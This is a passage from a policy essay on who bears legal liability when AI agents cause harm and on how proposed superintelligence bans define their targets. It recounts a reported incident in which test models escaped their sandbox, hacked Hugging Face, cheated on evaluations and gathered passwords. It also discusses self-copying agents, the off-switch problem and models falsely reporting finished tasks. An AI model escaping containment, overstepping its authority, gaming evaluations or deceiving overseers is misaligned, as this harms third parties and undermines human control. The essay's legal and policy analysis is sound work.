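Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, offer a more useful distinction. In their account, only the human user has goal autonomy, which means deciding what to achieve. The user hands over solution autonomy, which means deciding how to achieve it, to the agent. Reed and colleagues agree with Kaplan about goals, but they warn that an agent's choice of means can be unexpected. It may recruit untrustworthy helpers or break free of constraints that block the goal. Most of the harm in the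 incidents so far came from the means. For example, an agent booking a place in a gym class has a harmless goal, but it does harm if it cancels other people's places to get one.

An assigned goal can give a system a reason to resist the person who assigned it. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, mentions the "off-switch problem", which Stuart Russell and his colleagues described in 2016. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so nearly any task gives it a reason to stay on. Some of the models that copied themselves in experiments seem to have done so for roughly this reason. A system can therefore be independent even if a person gave it its goal.

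The history of computer worms, which had no goals, supports only part of the argument. Somebody wrote and released every one of them, but prosecutors could not always bring that person to court. American prosecutors convicted Robert Morris for the worm he released in 1988. In 2018 they also charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry, but they couldn't arrest him because he was in North Korea.

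### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

Kaplan wrote his essay the day after OpenAI announced that its models had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. He thinks the models did what people had told them to do, because models with goals of their own would have pursued those goals once they were out.

Several experts saw it the same way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge held that the models never strayed from their assignment and merely found an aggressive, unintended way to complete it (Fortune, 2026). In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos explains that AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any means available unless someone has trained them not to. OpenAI took a similar view in its first announcement, saying that the models were "hyperfocused" and went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal" (quoted in Kahn and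 Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

A month later, OpenAI described the incident differently. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and warns of "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI's accompanying technical report calls the actions unintended, but its description of them as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations" is consistent with Kaplan's argument.

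Much of the disagreement is about what the task was. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, and a stolen answer is useless for measuring that. A student who breaks into a teacher's office to steal exam answers is pursuing the goal of passing, but he is also defeating the purpose of the exam. Kaplan's description of the incident focuses on the goal being pursued, while OpenAI's focuses on the purpose of the test.

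Some of OpenAI's later findings fit Kaplan's reading badly. Many agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed the grading software would demand more. The continued attacks earned them no extra marks. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and passwords that might be useful to the whole group. One noted in its written reasoning that "we've diverged" from the original challenge. Some agents that came across the group's messages declined to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". All of them had been given the same kind of test, so the assignment alone can't explain why some attacked and others refused.

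Other findings support him. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The trouble came mostly from people giving problems that might have no solution to models that rarely gave up. People chose the training as well as the test, and OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training, in which the company had accidentally rewarded similar cheating.

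Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the models were pursuing success at their task but draws the opposite conclusion from Kaplan's. It argues that training for success produces goals at several levels. A model tries to complete its current task, to repeat what worked before, and to gain abilities that help with tasks in general. If so, a developer can give a system a goal without meaning to or knowing it. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, Lovely wrote in August that the exact instructions would help show whether the models had taken an order to hack too far or had cheated in a new way. He didn't expect the answer to change what he saw as the main lesson, that AI models are unpredictable and become riskier as they become more capable.

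Kaplan's reading is legally tougher on OpenAI, even though it sounds more relaxed about AI. If the models carried out their assignment, OpenAI is in much the same position as a company whose machine did what it was built for. If they departed from it in a way nobody directed, the company can say that it neither intended nor expected the break-in. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour, and neglect the test environment and managers' decisions, may end up building the company's defence for it.

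On either reading, though, a company had trained the models, lowered their safeguards and started the test. The incident supports the claim that somebody built or instructed the system, but whether existing law can hold them responsible is a separate question.

### The law that already applies

Several old branches of law could make someone pay for harm an AI system causes. They differ mainly in what the injured person has to prove.

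Negligence is the most general. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, failed to take it, and so caused a kind of damage a reasonable person would have foreseen. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss.

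OpenAI's account contains much of what a claimant would need. The company already used software to monitor models' written reasoning on many training runs, but didn't use it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company could object that it had to lower the safeguards, since testers can't learn much about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. That is a fair defence of removing the refusals, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the monitor, which wouldn't have affected the measurement.

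The question also depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen. It had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and the models got out through previously unknown flaws. But in late May, a team inside the company had noticed agents with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after a security alert, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

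Foreseeability is a bigger obstacle in other cases. Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took against them. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. Courts have a partial answer, because usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the way it came about. Each publicised incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. A company that deployed a capable agent without supervision in 2027 would find it hard to claim that a break-in was unforeseeable.

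Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The law has long applied it to people who keep dangerous animals or use explosives, on the view that those who create an unusual danger should pay for the harm however careful they were. It is unsettled whether strict liability should also apply to running a powerful AI agent. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a suit over other alleged harms from ChatGPT. The suit pleads strict liability alongside negligence and public nuisance, so a court may get the chance to decide the question.

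Product liability is a form of strict liability for defective goods. In the United States, courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Arnold (2023), in a statement to a group of senators, expected existing law to work well in some respects but warned that it might punish the wrong people and leave victims without compensation. In the version that the Institute for Law & AI published, Arnold asks Congress to settle whether AI systems are products by declaring that they are.

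Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability law of 1985, a developer of AI systems can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. The directive's preamble treats the developer as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but a court may presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its original text gave 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed in May.

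Even if this directive had been in force, it would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates only human beings and Hugging Face is a company. The model that did most of the damage was also an internal research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. The directive does not cover every loss a person might suffer, either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

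The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in the context of incidents that happened during testing, before any product was on sale. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Parliament is divided over bringing the idea back. A Green member argued for it: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

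Under the law of agency, an employer generally has to pay for the harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. People already call AI systems agents, but an AI system is not a legal person (some people propose to make it one), so it can't be an employee or agent in the legal sense. A court would have to apply the rule by analogy. Reed and colleagues doubt the analogy, because AI is less predictable than staff and can't reliably explain its decisions.

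The analogy also provides an excuse. An employer can escape liability when an employee goes far enough outside the job. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes a rogue agent in roughly these terms, as one that pursues its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that a California law signed in 2025 rules out one form of this excuse, since defendants can no longer escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

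Criminal law is the hardest to apply to AI agents because most crimes require intent. The main US statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. Morris argued that he had never meant his worm to do damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to enter the computers, which was all the intent the law required. When an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative, no person may have intended even the entry. A company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, and an AI system can't supply the missing intent.

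Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company faces any liability under the anti-hacking law when the bad actor is an autonomous agent. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) called the question untested, and reported that Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, wanted some way to hold companies accountable but wasn't going to sue.

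Others sued instead. In September, a public interest law group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought a case in California. It tries to get round the problem of intent by alleging that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It points to their decisions to switch off safeguards and to set tasks that the agents couldn't solve as intended. In its own suit of 16 November, the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and asks a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Both suits are recent and mainly ask for orders about future conduct, so they may not settle who has to compensate the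 victim of a break-in.

Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute and campaigns for legal frameworks for AI, thinks the case shows that corporate liability can work, because California knew whom to sue. That is true, but the case was unusually easy. OpenAI announced what its models had done, published a detailed report on its own mistakes and can afford to pay, and the weights stayed on its computers. A copy running somewhere else would be a much harder test of the argument.

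### A chain of copies

Suppose a travel agency runs an AI agent on an open-weight model it downloaded for free, and tells the agent to find cheap hotel rooms. When the work piles up, the agent tries to get through it faster by copying itself, weights included, to a badly protected server that an architecture firm uses to make 3D images. That copy installs another on a university server. The second copy, still looking for rooms, sends a hotel's booking system so many requests that the system fails for a week, and the hotel loses €200,000 in business.

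This scenario requires neither malice nor superintelligence. Open-weight models have already done similar copying in experiments, though no one has documented a chain like this one outside a laboratory.

| Event | Possible defendants | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installs a copy on the architects' server. | The travel agency as operator; the developer of the model. | Against the agency: it should have foreseen that the agent might enter other people's computers, took too little care, and so caused the architects' costs. Against the developer: a defect, or carelessness in designing or releasing the model. |
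| The copy installs another copy at the university. | The agency and the developer again; the architects, if they left their server open or ignored a warning. | Where the program came from, back to the agency, and that a second break-in was still a foreseeable result. Against the architects: that they owed strangers a duty to secure their server. |
| The copy at the university disables the hotel's booking system. | All of these, and the university. | Every link in the chain, the cause of the lost bookings, and that the law compensates a purely financial loss of this kind. |

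The architects have a reasonable claim if they can identify who ran the agent. The hotel, which suffered the large loss, has a much weaker claim that could fail at any of several points.

One problem is foreseeability. The agency would say that it asked for cheap rooms and had no idea its software could break into anything. The developer may have known this from its own tests but had no idea that a travel agency would leave the model running unsupervised. Reed and colleagues say this split is typical, since developers know more about a model's weaknesses, users know more about how they will use it, and nobody has all the information. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the many-hands problem and argue that duties to pass on information don't adequately solve it. Because the chain also includes two owners of badly protected machines, each defendant can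 argue that somebody else's carelessness was the real cause.

Finding the operator may be harder still. The hotel's records lead to the university, whose records, if it kept any, lead to the architects. The program is one of perhaps millions of identical downloads, so the weights don't show who ran them first. Even in July, Kahn and Forlini report, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it announced it on the 16th. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July by examining its own systems. If the operator has lost track of its agent, as the travel agency has, nobody on the operator's side is looking for such a connection.

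Lopez imagines a more extreme case, an agent called Lucy that has its own money, rents its own server and reproduces, while nobody can determine where it came from. He concedes that no one has documented such a system but sees no technical obstacle to one. Somebody would still have launched Lucy, on a laboratory's computers or a teenager's laptop, so it would still be true that a person is behind every machine. But that wouldn't help someone who had lost money, because nobody could trace Lucy to the person who launched it. Better ways of identifying agents would help with honest operators, and several proposals would register agents or their copies, but an agent that copies itself without permission is unlikely to register the copy.

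The developer of an open-weight model is also hard to sue successfully. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model or remove its safety limits, so the developer can argue that the defect wasn't there at release. The developer may also be in a country whose courts won't enforce a foreign judgment. The EU directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers and academics. It is less clear whether this exemption covers companies that give weights away to attract paying customers, but the hotel couldn't use the directive against them anyway because the hotel is a business.

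Even if the hotel wins its whole case, it may recover little. If the agency has €30,000, the hotel can get at most 15% of its loss from it. Stricter liability would make the case easier to win, but it wouldn't give the agency more money to pay with. Compulsory insurance, which most countries require of drivers, would help. So would joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. Arnold's proposals to Congress include joint and several liability and limits on powerful developers' freedom to shift responsibility to others by contract. The largest losses would exceed what nearly any defendant or insurer could pay. Few software companies, for example, could survive paying for the damage that NotPetya did.

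Some operators can't be sued even when everyone knows who they are. A reader commenting on Kaplan's essay agrees with him that the machine is not the real danger, but worries about AI inside organisations with sovereign immunity, such as armies and intelligence agencies. Engineers there can say they only built the system, and officials can say they relied on technical advice, which leaves nobody accountable. If an escaped agent had started in a government laboratory, a court might dismiss the hotel's case before hearing any evidence.

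These obstacles also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose the hotel has an even chance of finding the agency, then of proving its case, and then of collecting the money. It recovers its loss one time in eight, so the agency can expect to pay €25,000 for damage of €200,000. A €50,000 precaution that would certainly have prevented the damage is well worth buying for society as a whole, but it costs the agency twice what it expects to pay in compensation.

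If liability law is weak, legislators can strengthen it without defining superintelligence or imagining a machine with a will, so those who think existing law is enough could concede the weakness and keep most of their argument. Several bills attempt this. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports on one by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Liability would then depend on what the company knew and did rather than on who intended the break-in, a question that the law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate makes agents' actions hard to prosecute. Representative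 Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

This is a good reply in the case of companies like OpenAI. Such laws deal with current systems, and we already have the evidence that they are needed. They would also help the architects, but they would help the hotel less, because a better right to sue is of little use to someone who can't identify the defendant or collect from it.

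### Paying for the damage and stopping the program

Even a perfect system of compensation would not stop the program. The argument from human responsibility is mostly about who pays afterwards, which is a separate question from who can stop the program. Often the person who has to pay can also stop the harm, as when a factory owner who is liable for pollution can close the valve.

In July the answers were the same in principle, but OpenAI, the only organisation that could have switched the agents off, didn't realise for eleven days that it needed to. Its agents reached the open internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and only then began to stop the test runs. Hugging Face realised that something was wrong, but it could only defend its own computers.

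Ordinary law aimed at operators can deal with that kind of failure by requiring companies to monitor their agents and be able to halt them quickly. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for itself. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. The bill would also let the secretary of homeland security turn off an AI that might cause "catastrophic harm" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These measures depend on somebody still controlling the computers that run the model.

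In the chain of copies, the travel agency can't stop the program even if it admits everything and wants to help. It can switch off its own computer, but the copies at the architects' and the university would keep running. If it broke into those machines to delete the copies, it would probably commit the same offence its agent would have committed if an agent could commit offences. The architects and the university can each remove their own copy once they know about it. But a copy that has already moved on can come back, so all the owners would have to act at about the same time, and nobody is in charge of coordinating them.

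The best counterexample comes from ordinary cybercrime. In 2021, after hackers had left hidden access programs on mail servers across the United States, the FBI got a court's permission to enter hundreds of privately owned servers and delete those programs. Existing law allowed this without the owners' consent or a defendant. A court could presumably approve the same measure against an AI that was copying itself. But the programs the FBI deleted had stayed where the hackers put them, on machines within the court's reach. Against a worm as adaptable as the Toronto one, investigators would have to find and remove copies faster than the worm made new ones, and ask other governments for help whenever it crossed a border.

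## The argument that superintelligence cannot yet be defined in a statute

Opponents of the American and British bills doubt that any legislature can define superintelligence clearly enough to ban it, because nobody has seen one and experts disagree about what would count. Under a ban, an engineer would need to know before starting a training run, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whether finishing it would be a crime. By contrast, a court can award damages for harm that an AI system caused without deciding what kind of AI it was.

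### Why a ban needs a test

Courts in the United States refuse to enforce a criminal law if it is so vague that ordinary people can't work out what it forbids, or that prosecutors are free to pick whom to charge. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people who had earlier committed crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply the clause, judges had to imagine a typical version of the earlier crime and guess how dangerous it would be. The Court did not object to laws that depend on how risky a defendant's actual conduct was.

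By that reasoning, Congress could probably make it a crime to build an AI that passes a stated test, but it would have a weaker case for punishing people who build an AI that might one day lead to something worse.

Rules without prison terms can be less precise. A company that is unsure what a regulator means can ask, and if it guesses wrong, it loses money but its employees don't go to prison. Inspectors still need a test that leads them to the same conclusion about the same system, or companies will fight every finding in court.

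Ordinary usage would give a judge little help. President Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", as Roll Call reports. The US standards agency, NIST, seems to have followed him. Its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed a week after his remark, uses the term for the agency's work on testing, guidelines and standards. The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute in Washington, renamed its AI programme in November. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond defines the term as persistent, goal-directed agents that "exceed human experts along multiple dimensions". Several products on sale in 2026 arguably meet that definition.

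### The American bill, clause by clause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S.5493 in the Senate, prohibits building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system qualifies if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

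The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had started with a lower threshold. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, along with systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also gave "undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity, though an effective propaganda tool might be able to undermine a government.

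The bill then reaches further down. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, explains that it also covers "precursor" traits, meaning anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill names six. Between them, Schlangen and Roll Call name five:

- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
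- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Self-replication is not among these five traits. The omission may not matter much, because an AI that spreads by breaking into other people's machines, as the Toronto worm did, already has the hacking trait. The Fudan systems, which copied themselves to a device they were allowed to use, would be harder to bring under the definition. A prosecutor could try to rely on the general words "could lead to", but copying by itself doesn't make a model more capable.

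The forbidden acts are to "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with even one listed trait, whether inside or outside a company. The ban on internal use closes a gap, because a company could otherwise keep its most capable model off the market and use it to build the next one. OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The ban on possession covers anyone who downloads an open-weight model with a listed trait, and the ban on funding could make investors liable even if they have never seen the code.

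A separate clause pauses work on "advanced" AI, which according to Stan means any system whose training took at least 10^25 operations. Developers would have to stop immediately, and could resume only after a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had filled its posts and issued clear rules. The clause sets no date for the pause to end. A president who disliked the rules could prolong it by leaving posts empty. A president could also end it quickly by filling the posts and issuing weak rules.

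Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing anything to the public. An advisory board of experts would support the department. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Removing a capability is technically difficult because researchers can train a model to stop showing a skill, but a little further training often brings it back.

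The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and, for companies, dissolution by the government, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Trying the bill on a current model

OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the ban. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. The term usually means an AI that can reason about as well as a human in all areas. If Astra did qualify, it matched people and would have been illegal on release under the sponsors' first wording. Under the wording they introduced three weeks later, it would be illegal only if it also outperformed people.

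The definition refers to "domains or tasks", so whether a model meets it depends on which of the two one counts. Suppose an examiner sets 100 tasks in ten domains. Four domains, including programming and mathematics, have 20 tasks each because a computer can mark the answers, and the other six share the remaining 20. A model that beats people at 60 tasks, all in the first four domains, beats them in most of the tasks but in fewer than half of the domains. The prosecution would count tasks to argue that the model meets the definition, and the defence would count domains to argue that it doesn't.

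The examiner also has to choose which people to compare the model with, and whether to compare them on speed, cost or quality. A model might easily beat the average adult at most written work but lose to a team of specialists given a week. It might also be faster or cheaper than people but do worse work. Legislators can settle these choices in the statute and should not leave them to a jury.

Evaluators cannot test the other definition directly, because the test would be an attempt to disempower humanity. They would have to measure separate skills in a closed environment and infer the rest, as AISI did with replication, and that inference can overestimate or underestimate what a system can do.

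So jurors could reasonably disagree about whether Astra is a superintelligence. They would have much less room to disagree about the precursor traits. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face in July. Models in AISI's tests had reported finishing tasks they had never started, which is deception in the ordinary sense of the word. An agent that rewrites its own stored instructions arguably modifies its own functions. Schlangen quotes the press release announcing the bill, in which the sponsors say that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop now.

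He is right, judging by the wording he quotes. OpenAI couldn't lawfully develop Astra or use it internally, and its investors couldn't fund it. The clause would also apply far beyond the largest companies. In Palisade's experiments, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters broke into a server and copied itself. That model has the hacking trait, so everyone who had downloaded it, including the researchers who tested it, would possess a banned system.

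This also undermines much of the rest of the bill. A department that charters advanced AI needs some that it can lawfully approve. If every leading model has at least one precursor trait, the department could approve a model only after its developers had removed all such traits. These traits are tied to useful skills, since a model that can find and repair security flaws can usually exploit them too. Casar presumably doesn't want this result, since he said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

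The precursor clause applies to machines that already exist in large numbers, and only the reason for banning them lies in the future. Schlangen's objection therefore differs from the usual complaint that lawmakers are legislating for a machine that doesn't exist. A supporter could answer that current systems are dangerous enough to ban today, but that argument would be about the harm these systems do and could be made without the word "superintelligence".

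### Recklessness and ordinary research

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, a reckless person usually knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. Punishing that is normal. A driver who speeds through a school zone and kills a child can go to prison even though he meant no harm, and people who build dangerous technology should not escape punishment because they hoped no one would be hurt.

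The problem is combining recklessness with such a broad list. Everyone who works on a leading model knows there is a substantial risk that it will be able to hack or deceive, because most of its predecessors could. An engineer could therefore commit the offence just by doing routine maintenance on the training software. With a narrow list of grave capabilities and a published test, recklessness would work as it does elsewhere in the law, catching managers who had seen a bad result and ignored it.

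Jerry Kaplan objects that, without a clear test, a ban would have to stop all related research. Even a perfect test of finished systems would not fully answer him, because it wouldn't tell developers in advance which research to avoid. Developers train a model on a wide range of material and problems, and afterwards learn much of what it can do.

The replication experiments support him on this point. The Claude models improved mostly because they got better at installing large software packages, an ordinary skill that Anthropic's customers also want. A regulator who had read the company's research plans would have found nothing about self-replication to forbid.

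The law can deal with part of this by changing when the crime occurs. Developers already save copies of a model at intervals during training. A statute could require them to test these copies for a few named capabilities, report any positive result, and pause training until a regulator had reviewed it. An engineer who skipped the test or carried on after a bad result would then knowingly break the law. Kaplan could still object that the tests are poor, but he himself wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems, and they would have to use the same tests.

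### Laws that leave the details open

Legislatures often ban things they can't define precisely. The Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of American competition law, forbids every contract "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this covers almost any contract. Courts spent decades working out what it meant, and executives have gone to prison under it. In 1913 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the act was too vague for criminal cases. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases where a man's fate depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree.

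Drug law is a closer parallel, because chemists keep inventing substances that aren't on any list. Since 1986, federal law has treated a chemical intended for human consumption as a banned drug if it is "substantially similar" to one in structure and effect. The Atomic Energy Act instead lists plutonium and enriched uranium as special nuclear material and lets the regulator add others.

These examples show that a definition can be open without being void, but each relied on precedents or physical tests that a superintelligence statute would lack. Judges in 1890 could draw on centuries of cases about restraints of trade. A laboratory can compare two molecules, and an instrument can measure how far uranium has been enriched. No instrument measures superintelligence, so an agency that filled in the definition would have less guidance and more discretion.

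S.2938, a Senate bill from 2025, handles this better than the ban does. According to Congress Docket, it sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold, and lets the secretary of energy propose a different definition, which takes effect only if Congress approves it. Its definition of superintelligence also includes operating autonomously for long periods. The bill sets up a testing programme, not a ban, to help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human control. The text on Congress.wiki gives the secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent framework, and the options to be developed include nationalisation. A mistake in the bill's definition would put a company through some unnecessary testing but would not send anyone to prison.

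The best reply to the charge of vagueness is the charter system in the Sanders-Casar bill, which could work like the licensing of nuclear plants. A country that requires a licence to run a nuclear plant doesn't need a criminal law that describes every unsafe reactor. The crime is running one without a licence, which anyone can understand, and engineers argue with the regulator about safety before they build. Under the charter system, Congress would make it an offence to train a model above a stated size without a charter, or to hide test results from the department, and the department would decide in each case what was too dangerous. The word superintelligence could stay in the preamble, because neither offence would require a definition of it.

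That would give the department great power over a major industry, and Schlangen is unlikely to welcome it. But he would then be objecting to how much the state regulates, and companies would at least get their answer before spending the money.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a much less strict bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on the day Sanders announced his ban. Common Dreams reports that it would have NIST publish voluntary standards for deploying AI agents safely. Such standards don't need a precise definition because companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Casar objects to this approach, saying that leaving safety to each company's appetite for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

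### Three places to draw the line

A rule has to apply to some observable fact, whoever writes it. British law on embryo research is an example. In 1990 Parliament forbade keeping an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, or after a visible feature called the primitive streak appeared, if that came sooner. Parliament didn't try to settle when a human life begins to matter morally, which the committee led by Mary Warnock could not have settled. The limit is partly arbitrary, but scientists can check whether they are obeying it by using a calendar and a microscope.

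For AI, the main candidates are the computation used in training, the capabilities a system shows in tests, and its intended purpose.

Of the possible criteria, training compute comes closest to being as easy to check as a date, which is why existing laws already use it. For the usual kind of language model, a good estimate of training compute is C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is well over the Sanders-Casar threshold, although smaller and newer models outperform Llama 3.1.

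Palisade's self-copying Qwen model has only 27 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure it gave for an earlier generation, training took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the 10^25 threshold. A compute threshold would therefore cover an older chatbot but not a program that breaks into servers. A fixed threshold also covers fewer models of a given ability as training becomes more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two years.

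A definition based on measured capability comes closer to what worries people. Its main fault is that nobody knows whether a system meets it until somebody has built the system and tested it properly, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. It would also cover systems deliberately built to have a dangerous skill, such as security firms' hacking agents.

Arms control law already uses purpose to define what is banned. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals and their precursors unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their types and quantities fit those purposes. It needs this exception because some chemicals have both military and civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. The convention therefore requires factories to declare what they make, and an ink maker with a thousand times more thiodiglycol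 than it needs would have to explain the excess.

AI developers don't leave that kind of evidence. The same training run produces a coding assistant and, if the sponsors are right, a step towards superintelligence. A ban based on purpose would most easily catch companies that advertise their aim, and they could respond by changing their names. One such company is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024.

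| System | Caught by compute (10^25 operations)? | Caught by capability (one precursor trait)? | Caught by purpose (reaching superintelligence)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | Yes | Perhaps, if a little deception is enough | Arguable, since Meta was already aiming at general intelligence |
| The Qwen model that copied itself | Probably not | Yes, it can hack | No |
| A security firm's hacking agent, built on a small model | No | Yes | No |
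| A secret project that trains a small model on a large one's answers | Perhaps not | Only if somebody tests it | Yes, if a prosecutor can prove the aim |

The three lines fail in different cases, so they work better together than alone. The law can use compute to decide who has to test, because a regulator can check it before training starts, and use the test results to decide what happens to the model. Purpose is most useful at sentencing, to separate a company that misjudged a result from one that set out to break the law. The combination would still miss a small model trained in secret or an open-weight model that somebody improved after release.

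### Two narrower drafts

The British bill, drafted by ControlAI, also relies on precursors, but its response to them is milder. A material improvement in one of four skills obliges ministers to prescribe precautions, whereas under the American bill one trait makes the whole system illegal. An overly broad list would therefore make British developers take some unneeded precautions. Ministers could also update the precautions as the technology changed, without waiting for Parliament to pass a new act.

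The two lists, which reached their legislatures in the same month, only partly agree. Both include hacking and weapons, and British "manipulation" overlaps with American "deception". The British list adds acquiring money. The American one adds modifying one's own functions and speeding up AI research, which ControlAI's draft covers only if AI itself counts as high-risk technology. AI research looks like the more serious omission for superintelligence, but money matters more for an AI that must survive without an operator, since it has to pay for any computers it doesn't steal. These differences support the complaint that legislators are guessing which traits matter, though both lists include the two most obvious dangers.

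Casar has since moved towards a smaller proposal. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to S.5493. But Schlangen notes that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in that bill only once, without a definition.

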